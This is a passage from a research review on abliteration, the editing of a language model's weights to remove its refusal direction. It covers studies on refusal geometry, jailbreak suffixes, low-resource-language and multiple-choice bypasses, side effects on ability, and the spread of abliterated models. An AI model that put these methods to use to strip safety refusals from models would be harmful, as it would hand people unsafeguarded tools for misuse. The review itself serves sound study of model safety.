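Arditi and colleagues tested this by giving Llama 2's prompt to the edited Qwen models. Attack success fell only from 79.2% to 75.5% on the 7B model and from 84.3% to 78.0% on the 14B model, which they did not consider a significant change. They then tried 12 different system prompts, including none at all, on both 7B models. Attack success varied much more across prompts on Llama-2 7B, which averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, than on Qwen 7B, which averaged 76.7% with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. They suspect that Llama-2 models are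 more responsive to system-level instructions in general, but say that establishing this would take a more systematic study.

The gap shows that written instructions can still make an edited Llama-2 model withhold harmful answers. The edit removes the direction whatever the prompt contains, so these instructions must affect the reply in some other way. The model may not be refusing in the usual sense, since evasive or useless replies also lower the attack success rate.

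Anyone who downloads Llama 2 can delete the system prompt, so the gap does not show that its safety training protects a downloaded model, and 79.9% is a better guide than 22.6% to what that person could obtain. The lower figure is more relevant to a company that unwittingly builds a product on an edited model and adds a cautious system prompt. The comparison omits unedited models without a system prompt, so it does not strictly separate the effect of the edit from the effect of deleting the prompt. Deleting the prompt alone probably has little effect, because the chat templates that the group lists contain no system prompt, and the unedited models refused nearly all of the 100 requests in its earlier test.

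### What later variants assume about refusal

Before abliteration, from 2020 onwards, researchers used projections to erase protected attributes, such as gender, from a model's representations, and then checked whether a classifier could still detect them. Shi and colleagues observe that the weight edit uses the same construction, but that researchers using it test what behaviour survives. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) uses weight orthogonalisation as a defence, to remove backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger in the prompt.

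Young groups the later abliteration methods by their definition of refusal, which determines what they project out. Many still assume a single direction but define it more narrowly, because a difference between two averages may include components unrelated to refusal, and removing these can damage other behaviour. Projected abliteration, for instance, assumes that the component the direction shares with the average activation on harmless requests is not part of refusal, and does not remove it. Jacobian-space ablation also looks for a single direction, but identifies it by its effect on the model's later computations.

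Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) question another assumption, that the component along the direction is zero when a model isn't refusing. In the toy example, harmless requests have an average component of −1. Ablation sets every component to 0, so it shifts harmless requests as well as harmful ones. On their account, refusal would still vary along one direction, but the neutral point would be the value that harmless requests normally have rather than zero.

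Other methods assume that refusal involves several directions. Requests about weapons and requests about self-harm, for example, might trigger refusal in different ways, and an average over both would represent neither very well. Some of these methods look for a few separate directions, and others look for a subspace, the set of all combinations of a few directions. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* represents refusal as a four-dimensional subspace. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) propose a concept cone, a set of directions whose positive combinations can all control refusal. The projection formula extends easily to several directions, but each additional direction removed leaves the model one fewer dimension for representing other things.

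Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), the default method in version 2.0 of the abliteration tool Heretic, does not use directions. It assumes only that refusal depends on differences in what individual matrices produce for harmful and harmless requests. For each matrix, it searches for a change that makes the outputs for harmful requests resemble those for harmless requests while preserving the latter. This assumption allows refusal to lie along one direction, along several, or in a region with no simple shape.

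This flexibility requires some of the optimisation that the original method avoided, because ARA has to search for its edit. It still needs no harmful answers, and it treats each matrix separately instead of training the whole model. On models of 22 to 32 billion parameters, Young reports a median of 81 minutes on one GPU for a complete ARA run, which tries many candidate edits, and 18 minutes for direction-based methods.

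Young warns against treating a comparison of these methods as a test of the theories behind them, because the methods also differ in how much of a matrix they may change and in how they search for the edit. If ARA removed more refusals than a one-direction method, the reason might be that refusal has no single direction, or only that ARA can make larger changes. Wang and Veitch object to optimised edits because a flexible enough search can produce a behaviour through parts of the model not normally used for it. This objection applies more to ARA than to a difference between two averages.

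## Is refusal really a single direction?

People often mean different things when they say refusal is a single direction. One claim is that changing one direction is enough to switch refusal on or off. A stronger claim is that the model encodes refusal in one dimension. The broadest is that the same direction causes every kind of refusal, whether a request is dangerous, impossible to answer or ruled out by an instruction. Arditi and colleagues tested the first claim, and only for harmful requests, so their results leave the third open. They also leave the second open, because a model could encode refusal in several dimensions and still stop refusing once someone deletes one of them.

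The claim about control has held up well for harmful requests. The evidence on representation is mixed, and some of the disagreement is over definitions. The claim about scope is false for the models tested.

### How many directions does control take?

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) measured how many directions are needed to control refusal. They extracted subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions from the differences between activations on harmful and harmless requests. In both models they tested, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, control levelled off at one dimension. Adding a single direction induced refusal nearly as well as adding several, and ablating a single direction was enough to suppress it. Ablating three or more began to make Qwen's replies incoherent.

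The group built its subspaces with three standard statistical methods, which yield different directions. All three worked on Qwen, and two worked on Llama. One direction is therefore enough to suppress refusal, but several different directions can do so.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, whose objection to ablation's zero point came up earlier, also treat refusal as varying along one direction. Their edit sets the component along r̂ to its average for harmless requests instead of zero. With ν as the mean activation on those requests, it is

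x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx) + r̂(r̂ᵀν) + αr

The first two terms are ordinary ablation, the third restores the harmless average, and α sets how much refusal to add. In the earlier toy example, setting α to 0 moves every activation to the harmless average of −1, and setting it to 1 moves them all to the harmful average of 4. The word "affine" in the paper's title describes a linear function with an added constant.

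The correction matters most in models whose activations lie far from zero. Marshall and colleagues tested ten models, including a recurrent network called Hermes Eagle RWKV v5. In that model, ordinary ablation produced strings of digits and word fragments, while the affine edit produced coherent answers. So when a model produces gibberish after ablation, the cause may be a badly chosen zero point rather than a refusal mechanism with many dimensions. The affine edit still did not give perfect control, and Llama 3 8B came close only when the group overshot by setting α to −0.5 and 1.5. The group suggests that the vector may be imprecise or ablation may not erase everything the model encodes about refusal.

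### Concept cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging. They froze the model, started from a random vector and adjusted it to meet three conditions. Ablating the vector should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it should barely change replies to harmless requests. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, ablating the resulting vectors worked about as well as ablating the difference-in-means vector.

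The group then looked for concept cones, which are sets of directions that can all control refusal. Each cone contains every combination of a few basis vectors with weights of zero or more. In two dimensions, for example, the basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) generate (0.6, 0.8) and every other direction between them, but not (−1, 0), which would push against refusal.

To test a cone, the group sampled 256 directions from it and ablated each one separately. The group found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models tested. The least effective directions in a cone became much weaker as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, adding dimensions beyond four brought no further benefit.

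These results show that more than one direction can control refusal, but they are weaker evidence about how a model represents it. Suppose a model refuses whenever the two entries of an activation add up to more than 5, and a harmful request produces (4, 4). Deleting either entry leaves a sum of 4, so the model complies. Deleting the component along (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.64, −0.48), so it complies again. The same is true of every direction between the two axes. These directions form a two-dimensional cone, yet the decision depends on a single number, the sum. Real networks are much more complicated, but finding a cone does not by itself show how many dimensions the decision has.

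### Why orthogonal directions can still interact

Wollschläger and colleagues also asked whether different refusal directions act separately. It is tempting to assume that they do if they are orthogonal. For two orthogonal unit vectors r and v, deleting v from an activation leaves the component along r unchanged:

rᵀ(x − v(vᵀx)) = rᵀx

This is true only where the deletion happens. Later layers compute their outputs from the altered activation, and those outputs may contain more or less of r than before. The group found a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction, and ablating either one made the activations in later layers align less with the other. Two orthogonal directions can therefore influence the same mechanism.

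This led the group to a stricter criterion, which it calls representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) The group added this condition to its search and still found several refusal directions in each model. Ablating any of them produced more harmful answers than ablating a random vector, although each new direction tended to be less effective than those before it.

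In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several independent directions together worked better than ablating just one of them, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain. The group concludes that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal.

Wang and Veitch's objection to optimised edits applies here, since gradient descent may find directions that the unedited model does not use. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this by optimising adversarial suffixes to suppress one of the independent directions. The suffixes suppressed it and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. Text can therefore change how strongly the model expresses this direction, though this was shown only with optimised suffixes. The group also acknowledges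 that training all its directions towards the same target replies may have hidden more distinct mechanisms. Even fully independent signals could feed into one decision, as the two entries do in the example above.

In *SOM Directions are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) obtained several directions without optimising them against the model's replies. They used a self-organising map, which spreads a set of points over a dataset so that each point represents one region. They trained the map on activations from harmful requests and derived one direction from each point. They proved that a map with a single point converges to the mean of the data, which makes difference-in-means a special case of their method. According to Young, they reported that ablating several of these directions suppresses refusal better than ablating one. Young adds that even if refusal were represented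 in several dimensions, this would not prove that an edit has to remove all of them.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Arditi and colleagues could not tell whether their vector represented refusal or the harm that leads to it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) investigated this question by comparing two positions in the prompt, the last token of the user's request and the last of the fixed markers between the request and the reply. The model has processed the whole request by either position, but removing the markers reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2 7B, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 7B.

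To find out what each position encodes, the group examined harmful requests that the models answered and harmless ones that they refused. At the end of the request, the activations grouped mainly by harmfulness, so an answered harmful request resembled other harmful requests. At the end of the markers, they grouped mainly by whether the model refused, so the same request resembled harmless requests that the model had answered.

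The group then computed a difference-in-means direction at each position. In Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Both could make the models refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction did this in up to 94% of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100%, but the harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

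A further test separated the two effects. After each request, the group added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Subtracting the harmfulness direction from a harmful request changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. It should have if the refusal direction carried the model's assessment of harm. The vector that abliteration removes therefore seems closer to refusal than to harm, at least when extracted from the last marker.

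An abliterated model may thus still distinguish harmful from harmless requests internally while answering both. This is geometrically plausible because when two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1, projecting one out leaves the other with √(1 − 0.1²), or 99.5%, of its length. Later layers could still weaken the harmfulness signal, as they did with Wollschläger and colleagues' orthogonal directions. Fine-tuning provides some indirect evidence that the distinction can survive. After Zhao and colleagues trained a model on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers, it answered new harmful requests too, but its internal harmfulness score for those requests barely changed.

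Jailbreak prompts showed a similar split between refusal and harmfulness. Adversarial suffixes and jailbreak templates usually lowered the refusal score, but in some cases the harmfulness score stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness score too. The suffix results support the earlier hint from Vicuna 13B and Qwen 1.8B that a suffix can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful, and here both measurements come from the same models.

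The group turned the harmfulness score into a filter called Latent Guard. It detected 75% of successful persuasion attacks on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate filter. For template attacks on the same model, Latent Guard detected 53.5% and Llama Guard 3 detected 91.4%. A company that hosts an edited model could run such a filter, but someone who removed refusal on purpose would have no reason to.

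### Eleven kinds of refusal

Chat models also decline harmless requests, such as questions that leave out essential information, require an ability the model lacks or treat the model as a person. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six kinds concern safety, content policy or professional advice. Four concern the model's limits or requests that are incomplete or indeterminate, and the last is over-refusal. For each kind, the researchers computed a difference-in-means direction from 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 that do not.

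In Gemma, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to orthogonal. Directions for safety and content policy were more similar to each other than to those for limits or missing information. Joad and colleagues emphasise the differences, but a similarity of 0.5 is also far above chance, since two random directions in several thousand dimensions almost always have a similarity near zero. If each direction were the sum of a shared part and a part of its own, with all these parts at right angles, a similarity of 0.5 would mean that the shared part was about 0.71 times as long as the whole direction.

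Adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect on how often a model refused. The group tested this on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each. In Gemma, every direction raised the refusal rate to 92–100% on harmful prompts and 93–100% on harmless ones. None made the model better at telling the two apart. Rates this close to 100% could hide differences between directions, but the group found broadly the same trade-off when it added them at lower strengths. The direction for incomplete requests in Qwen was an exception, leaving both rates close to 50%.

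The directions differed more in how the model refused. One made it stress that it is not human, another produced short expressions of confusion, and others led to moral judgements or professional disclaimers.

The kinds of refusal differed more under ablation. Ablating a direction derived from safety refusals almost eliminated safety refusals, but refusal rates stayed at roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for the four kinds that concern limits or missing information. This is direct evidence against the claim about scope.

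The group also computed a direction from a mixture of all 11 kinds. On a common pool of prompts that the unmodified models had refused, ablating this mixed direction removed 87.1% of refusals in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama and 81.1% in Gemma. Ablating the safety direction removed only 12.5%, 14.1% and 1.8%. These last figures are hard to reconcile with the near-elimination of safety refusals, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. But the mixed direction is still a single vector, so many of the failures that seem to require several directions may come from computing one direction from too narrow a set of prompts.

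### A shared core of features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to see why such different directions have similar effects. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a weighted sum of directions from a large learned dictionary. Training penalises it for using many directions at once, so only a few have non-zero weights for each activation. Researchers call these directions latents or features, and can often describe what a latent responds to, such as requests about illegal goods. The method can split a difference-in-means vector, which mixes everything that distinguishes two sets of prompts, into more specific parts.

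For each kind of refusal, the group selected the ten features that were active much more often on correctly refused prompts than on correctly answered ones. Adding the average of their directions reproduced the trade-off between refusal and over-refusal in Gemma and Llama, while randomly chosen features had much weaker effects. Some of the selected features recurred across all kinds of refusal, but many appeared in only one or a few, such as those linked to legal disclaimers or to replies like "I don't understand".

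A common core with more specific additions would explain why the directions are distinct but have similar effects. This explanation depends on the autoencoders, though, and the group used a language model to help label the features. The group also looked only at the token just before the reply, where the model may already have combined several earlier signals. Joad and colleagues cite Prakash and colleagues, who found refusal features that stay inactive until earlier ones are suppressed, so an experiment on an unmodified model would miss them.

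### Refusing because of an instruction

Wang and colleagues found a kind of refusal that the direction for safety refusals does not control. When they told models to refuse every request, including harmless ones such as a question about nuclear fission and fusion, ablating that direction had little effect on the refusals. But telling models to decline only harmful requests did not protect them from the ablation.

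The group then tried to find directions specific to instructed refusal, using pairs of refusing and compliant replies to the same harmless question. Even a five-dimensional subspace did not reliably control these refusals. Ablating the subspace left the refusals in place in Llama, while in Qwen it changed them but also made many replies incoherent.

Wang and colleagues infer that instructed refusal has a richer geometry. That may be right, but they extracted the safety-refusal directions by comparing prompts alone and the instructed-refusal directions by comparing prompts with finished replies attached. A direction computed at the end of a reply may reflect the text of a refusal without affecting the decision to refuse. The experiment shows that these subspaces fail, but a better method might still find a small one that works.

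### Other languages and answer formats

If refusal of harmful requests depends on one direction, a harmful request that fails to activate it should get an answer. Evidence from languages with little training data fits this prediction. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) put 385 harmful requests into 18 languages and tested three models. They cite earlier work that found the same refusal direction operating in several languages, so they looked for where it stops activating.

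With plain translation, Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse about 8% of harmful requests in languages with abundant training data, such as English and Spanish. In the two language groups with the least data, which include Swahili and Yoruba, the average exceeded 70%. Linear classifiers trained on the model's activations detected harmful requests well in all but the lowest-resource languages, even in some where the model usually complied. In those languages, the activations contained information about harm but did not extend far enough along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal.

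The figures probably overstate how many answers were useful to an attacker. Ifebi and colleagues counted every reply that a judge model did not label a refusal, and their filter for incoherent replies checked features such as language and length, not whether the reply addressed the request. A classifier's success does not prove that the model uses the same information.

The format of the answer can have a similar effect. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) compared multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity with open-ended versions made by removing the options. Llama-3.1-8B refused many of the open-ended questions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones. For questions it usually refused in open-ended form, the cosine similarity between its activations and the refusal direction fell from about 0.11–0.12 to 0.035–0.038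 when the options were included, close to the 0.03 for harmless questions.

Epifantsev and colleagues then disabled ten attention heads that help the model choose a letter. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of a typical first word of a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. The letter-choosing process therefore seems to compete with refusal, though most of the suppression remained. The evidence was much weaker in Qwen3-8B, the second model.

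These studies support the claim that the direction controls refusal, because models rarely refused when the direction was weak. They also show that its activation depends on more than how harmful a request is, since the language or the required form of the answer can keep it inactive.

### Disagreements about facts and about the word "single"

Some of the dispute is purely verbal. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes refusal as distributed across many dimensions because the entries of its steering vector shrink gradually in size, with no small group dominating. But a single direction can have many large entries, and (0.6, 0.8), for example, has two. The number of large entries depends on the coordinates used to write the vector, so it cannot show how many directions refusal needs.

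"Single" can also mean that only one such direction exists, which concept cones refute. Arditi and colleagues made the weaker claim that such a direction can be found. Whether Marshall and colleagues' account still counts as one direction depends on whether the term includes a non-zero reference point. These questions of definition don't affect what happens when someone edits a model.

Other disagreements are factual. Wang and colleagues found almost no benefit from ablating more than one direction, while Piras and colleagues and Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating several did help. The studies used different models, prompts and ways of choosing directions, and extra directions help more when the first is weak. A fair test would compare the best single direction with the best set of several on the same requests. Young also cites Pan and colleagues, who found one dominant refusal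 direction in Llama-3-8B and smaller orthogonal directions that modify its effect, including one related to role-play.

A single direction can control refusal in models of up to 72 billion parameters, but it is unclear whether the finer structure found in small models looks the same at that size. Zhao, Joad and Wang and their colleagues tested models of at most nine billion parameters, and the largest model in which Wollschläger and colleagues report cones has 14 billion. In the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported cones of more dimensions.

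## What else changes when refusal is removed?

Weight orthogonalisation removes the refusal direction for every request, including harmless ones. If the model used that direction only to refuse, its other answers would stay the same. Arditi and colleagues call their edit surgical and report minimal effects on other abilities. Later studies support this for many benchmark scores, but some edits have caused large losses in mathematics and coding. One draft study also found that edited models make different decisions.

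### The 2024 benchmark scores

Arditi and colleagues ran four benchmarks on each model before and after the edit. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects, ARC contains school science questions, and GSM8K contains multi-step school maths problems. TruthfulQA contains questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. The table gives the percentage scores of the largest model in each family, before and after the edit.

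| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 51.5 → 51.7 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 64.9 → 65.6 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama-2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 65.4 → 65.2 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 71.8 → 71.5 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 67.6 → 67.2 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

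On MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, no score moved by more than 1.5 points, and some rose. The smaller models gave similar results. Except in Qwen 7B and Yi 34B, the edited models' scores stayed within the 99% confidence intervals of the originals. Following a public leaderboard, the researchers left out the chat template, the markers that normally surround a user's message, so they did not test the models quite as people use them.

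TruthfulQA scores fell in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Each drop is small, but if the scores were equally likely to rise or fall, all five would fall only about 3% of the time. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA has questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. A model that no longer refuses might well answer them differently. Yang and colleagues had seen the same drop after removing refusals by fine-tuning, so it is probably not specific to projection. It is unclear from the scores whether the edit damaged the models' factual knowledge or only made them more likely to repeat falsehoods.

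### Losses that depend on the edit

Since 2024, programmers have released tools that automate abliteration in different ways. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) tested four of them on 16 models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Not every tool could process every model, and only three models have scores for both the original and versions edited by several tools. None of these three lost more than 1.6 points on MMLU or on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Their GSM8K scores, in percent, varied much more.

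| Model | Original | Heretic | DECCP | ErisForge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6 | 40.1 | 43.6 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5 | 48.4 | 47.6 | 48.3 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 70.9 | 52.1 | 72.4 | 70.5 |

The 95% confidence interval for each score is about ±2.5 points. Yi's loss of 18.8 points after the Heretic edit is far too large to be sampling error, and DeepSeek's loss of 4.5 points is probably real. The other seven changes are about 1.5 points or less and could easily be noise. Yi accounts for most of Heretic's average loss of 7.8 points.

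Young suggests that the parts of a model responsible for refusal may overlap with those it uses for mathematical reasoning. But the other two tools left Yi's score almost unchanged, so the loss may be due to the particular edit. Those tools may also have preserved more ability because they removed fewer refusals. Young counted the remaining refusals only for Heretic, and says future work should compare tools at the same refusal rate. Each edit also came from a single run, and another run of the same tool might have done more or less damage.

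The newer comparison in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* covers 42 edited versions of ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Young tested them on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and coding, and their average scores changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. Some scores on single tests fell further. One edit of OLMo-2-32B, for example, lowered its score by 13.2 points on MBPP, a test of short programming tasks.

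The correction for output gains described earlier, which Young tested separately from the 42, did the most damage. It removed extra refusals from Gemma 4 31B but lowered the model's average score by 21.4 points and its score on HumanEval, another coding test, by 53 points.

Removing refusal thoroughly does not always lower scores this much. Young also tested eight abliterated models published by others. Four of them refused less than Young's best edit of the same original model, and their average scores stayed within one point of the original's.

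Edited models also tend to refuse fewer harmless requests, which many users would welcome. Young gave the models 350 such requests, and over-refusal fell significantly in 41 of the 42 edited versions. But edited models often still use cautious language. In the 2025 comparison, a search for stock refusal phrases counted 72.2% of harmful requests as answered, while a trained classifier counted 95.7%. Most of the difference came from replies that gave an answer but kept a disclaimer.

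### What the usual damage check misses

Heretic tries to limit damage by comparing the original and edited models' predictions for the first token of replies to harmless requests. It measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives token i the probability P(i) and the edited model gives it Q(i), the divergence is

D = Σ P(i) log(P(i)/Q(i))

with the sum running over all tokens. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the edit changes their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2. Then D = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.2), or about 0.037 with natural logarithms. Identical predictions give zero.

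The first token is a poor guide to the rest of a long answer. A solution to a maths problem can take hundreds of tokens, and one early mistake can spoil the rest. In the 2025 comparison, Heretic's edit of DeepSeek had a divergence of only 0.043 but lowered the model's GSM8K score by 4.5 points. The edit of Mistral had a divergence of 0.317 and left the score almost unchanged.

Young later found no correlation between first-token divergence and the change in ability across 56 edited models (−0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1), so someone who checks only the first token could publish a badly damaged model without noticing. Young also took the original models' replies to harmless requests and calculated how much less probable each token became under the edited model. This whole-answer measure had a stronger correlation with the change in ability (−0.48), and models that departed further from the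 original's answers tended to lose more ability.

### Decisions in a task without refusals

Benchmarks measure ability, but an edit might also change a model's inclinations, such as how optimistic or cautious it is. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) looked for such changes in a task unrelated to refusal. The paper is a draft by an independent researcher and covers only two model families, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.

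The four models were the two originals and an abliterated version of each, and all received the same text. Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read briefs from four analysts and the transcript of a debate, then bet on whether a stock would rise or fall. It also had to state its confidence and write one sentence arguing against its decision. Fafuła used 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks and repeated each decision five times, for 5,400 decisions per model.

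The original models never refused the task, so the edit had no refusals to remove. Whether a share price rises or falls in a given week is also close to random, so a consistent difference between two models would reflect their inclinations rather than their forecasting skill.

The abliterated models bet on a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in Gemma (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0) and 7.4 points in Qwen (5.0 to 9.7). This is the strongest result in the draft because Fafuła preregistered the prediction before collecting the data. Betting on a rise more often did not improve the models' investment performance. On large companies, abliterated Gemma gained more than the original in weeks when the market rose and lost more in weeks when it fell.

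After abliteration, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 fell by only 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. However, the share of Gemma's decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%. These comparisons are exploratory. Fafuła had predicted that abliteration would make very low confidence rarer, but hardly any decisions fell below the preregistered threshold of 0.45, even in the original models.

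In the sentences arguing against their own decisions, both abliterated models used fewer words expressing uncertainty. The rate fell from 3.68 to 2.73 per 100 words in Gemma and from 3.46 to 1.29 in Qwen. Both models also used more words such as "although" and "despite". Fafuła settled on the word lists only after the run, so this finding is exploratory too.

Reduced ability does not seem to explain the differences. For example, the two Qwen models followed the formatting instructions equally well but still made different decisions. However, the experiment cannot show that the refusal direction is responsible. Both edited models came from one uploader, and there was no comparison model with an equally large edit in a random direction, so any edit of that size might have shifted the decisions.

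Differences in packaging can also look like effects of abliteration. In a pilot, Fafuła compared an original model with an edited one compressed by different software, and the later, cleaner experiment overturned the pilot's main result. In the first full run, the abliterated Gemma came with an outdated chat template that garbled its instructions, so Fafuła discarded that run and repeated it with the original template.

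Abliteration can leave a model's other biases in place. Young cites work by Ko, who found that it did not remove a bias about Taiwan that depends on the script the user writes in.

### Compliance and competence

An edited model that stops refusing may still answer badly. In Young's main tests, a classifier labelled 75.1% of the non-refusals as harmful. Gibberish was rare, so most of the remaining quarter must have been coherent replies without recognisably harmful content. Answers that the classifier labels as harmful may also contain mistakes that make them useless.

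In *Ablating Safety*, David and Gervais (2026) measured willingness and skill separately. They gave open-weight models of at most three billion parameters legitimate security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code and classifying software flaws, as well as harmful requests that fell outside such work. They removed the refusal direction while the models ran, without changing the weights.

In the experiment mentioned earlier, the security score rose only from 0.46 to 0.50, while the share of harmful requests answered rose from 0.10 to 0.47. The models became much more willing to help with misuse but hardly better at the legitimate work. The figures for harmful requests are imprecise because the test included only ten of them. The two scores also come from different tasks, so they do not show how good the harmful answers were.

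For comparison, David and Gervais fine-tuned models on separate examples of security tasks. This raised the security score to 0.87 but the share of harmful requests answered only to 0.13. Lack of training limited these models on the security tasks more than refusal did, although fine-tuning may also have taught them the answer format the test expected. Removing four directions gave a security score of 0.51 and left the share of harmful requests answered at 0.10, so removing more directions does not always reduce refusals further.

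In larger models, refusal can hide considerable skill. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) asked Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to rewrite safe Python programs so that they contained SQL injection, a well-known flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. They wanted to produce training examples for software that detects such flaws. Three automatic checkers examined the results, and two of the researchers reviewed every program that a checker flagged.

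The unedited 14B model refused every request. The 7B model refused 73% of requests based on one collection of programs and 5% of those based on another, and the 3B model refused almost none. After abliteration, all three refused few or no requests, and more than 93% of their programs were syntactically valid. The 14B model introduced the flaw in 88–97% of cases and the 7B model in 89–90%. The 3B model, which had rarely refused even before abliteration, often lacked the ability to do the task and succeeded in only 25–48% of cases.

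Carleo and colleagues accepted an edited model only if it passed checks for coherent output and low perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If it failed, they repeated the edit with different settings. The results show that a checked edit can preserve coding ability, but not how often an unchecked one does. They also cover only one well-documented flaw and don't measure how much edited models help real attackers.

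Prompt jailbreaks can reduce competence much more than abliteration does. Young cites Nikolić and colleagues, who tested jailbreaks on models trained to refuse harmless subjects and found that accuracy fell by up to 92%. They could check whether answers on these subjects were correct, which is difficult and risky with instructions for a weapon. The loss came from changing the prompt rather than the weights, so the figure does not measure how much abliteration reduces accuracy. An attacker who has the weights can usually avoid such a loss by editing the model, if the original could do the task.

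## How did abliterated models spread, and how many are there?

Once someone uploads an abliterated model to a model hub, other people can use it without editing anything themselves. Hugging Face, the main hub for language models, listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and over 6,000 in May 2026, according to WXXI News. Other counts run as high as 29,000, partly because they include models altered by other methods and several copies of the same model.

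### From a forum post to a community practice

Uncensored models are older than abliteration. People began uploading more of them in mid-2023, after Meta released Llama 2, and most were made by fine-tuning. The April 2024 forum post by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues gave hobbyists another method. Hobbyists called the resulting models "abliterated", a blend of "ablated" and "obliterated", which distinguished them from the fine-tuned ones.

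In June 2024 Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning engineer well known among users of open-weight models, published an article about abliteration on Hugging Face. The article introduced the technique to people who did not read research forums, and the general technology press covered it. t3n's *Abliteration*, a German news report on the article, describes the technique as effective but fairly complex, and suggests it only to readers with enough technical skill. It also reports Labonne's view that abliteration shows how fragile safety fine-tuning is.

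For the next year and a half, people mostly made these edits by hand, one model at a time. Anyone who wanted an abliterated model but could not make one had to rely on the few people who made and shared them.

### A survey of 8,608 repositories

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), by Bahrad Sokhansanj of Drexel University, is the most detailed study of these models. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for repositories (the folders in which uploaders publish models) whose names, tags or descriptions suggested that someone had removed a model's safeguards. His search terms included "abliterated", "uncensored", "jailbreak", "unlock" and "roleplay". He kept only models that generate text, and he included unclear cases.

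The survey therefore covers much more than abliterated models. It includes fine-tuned models and merges, which combine the weights of several models into one. It probably also includes some models whose safeguards nobody removed, since an uploader may label a model "roleplay" because it writes good fiction.

By 9 September 2025, Sokhansanj had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts. Hugging Face held more than two million models at the time, so these made up about 0.4% of the total. Monthly uploads grew fastest in the second half of 2024 and slowed in the months before the survey ended.

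Sokhansanj links the growth to companies' releases of important new open-weight models. Uploads tended to jump after these releases, which suggests that people were ready to alter each model as it appeared. He attributes the later slowdown to a shortage of notable new releases. The timing of the growth also fits the spread of abliteration after Labonne's article, but his search pools all the methods, so it cannot show how much of the growth came from abliteration.

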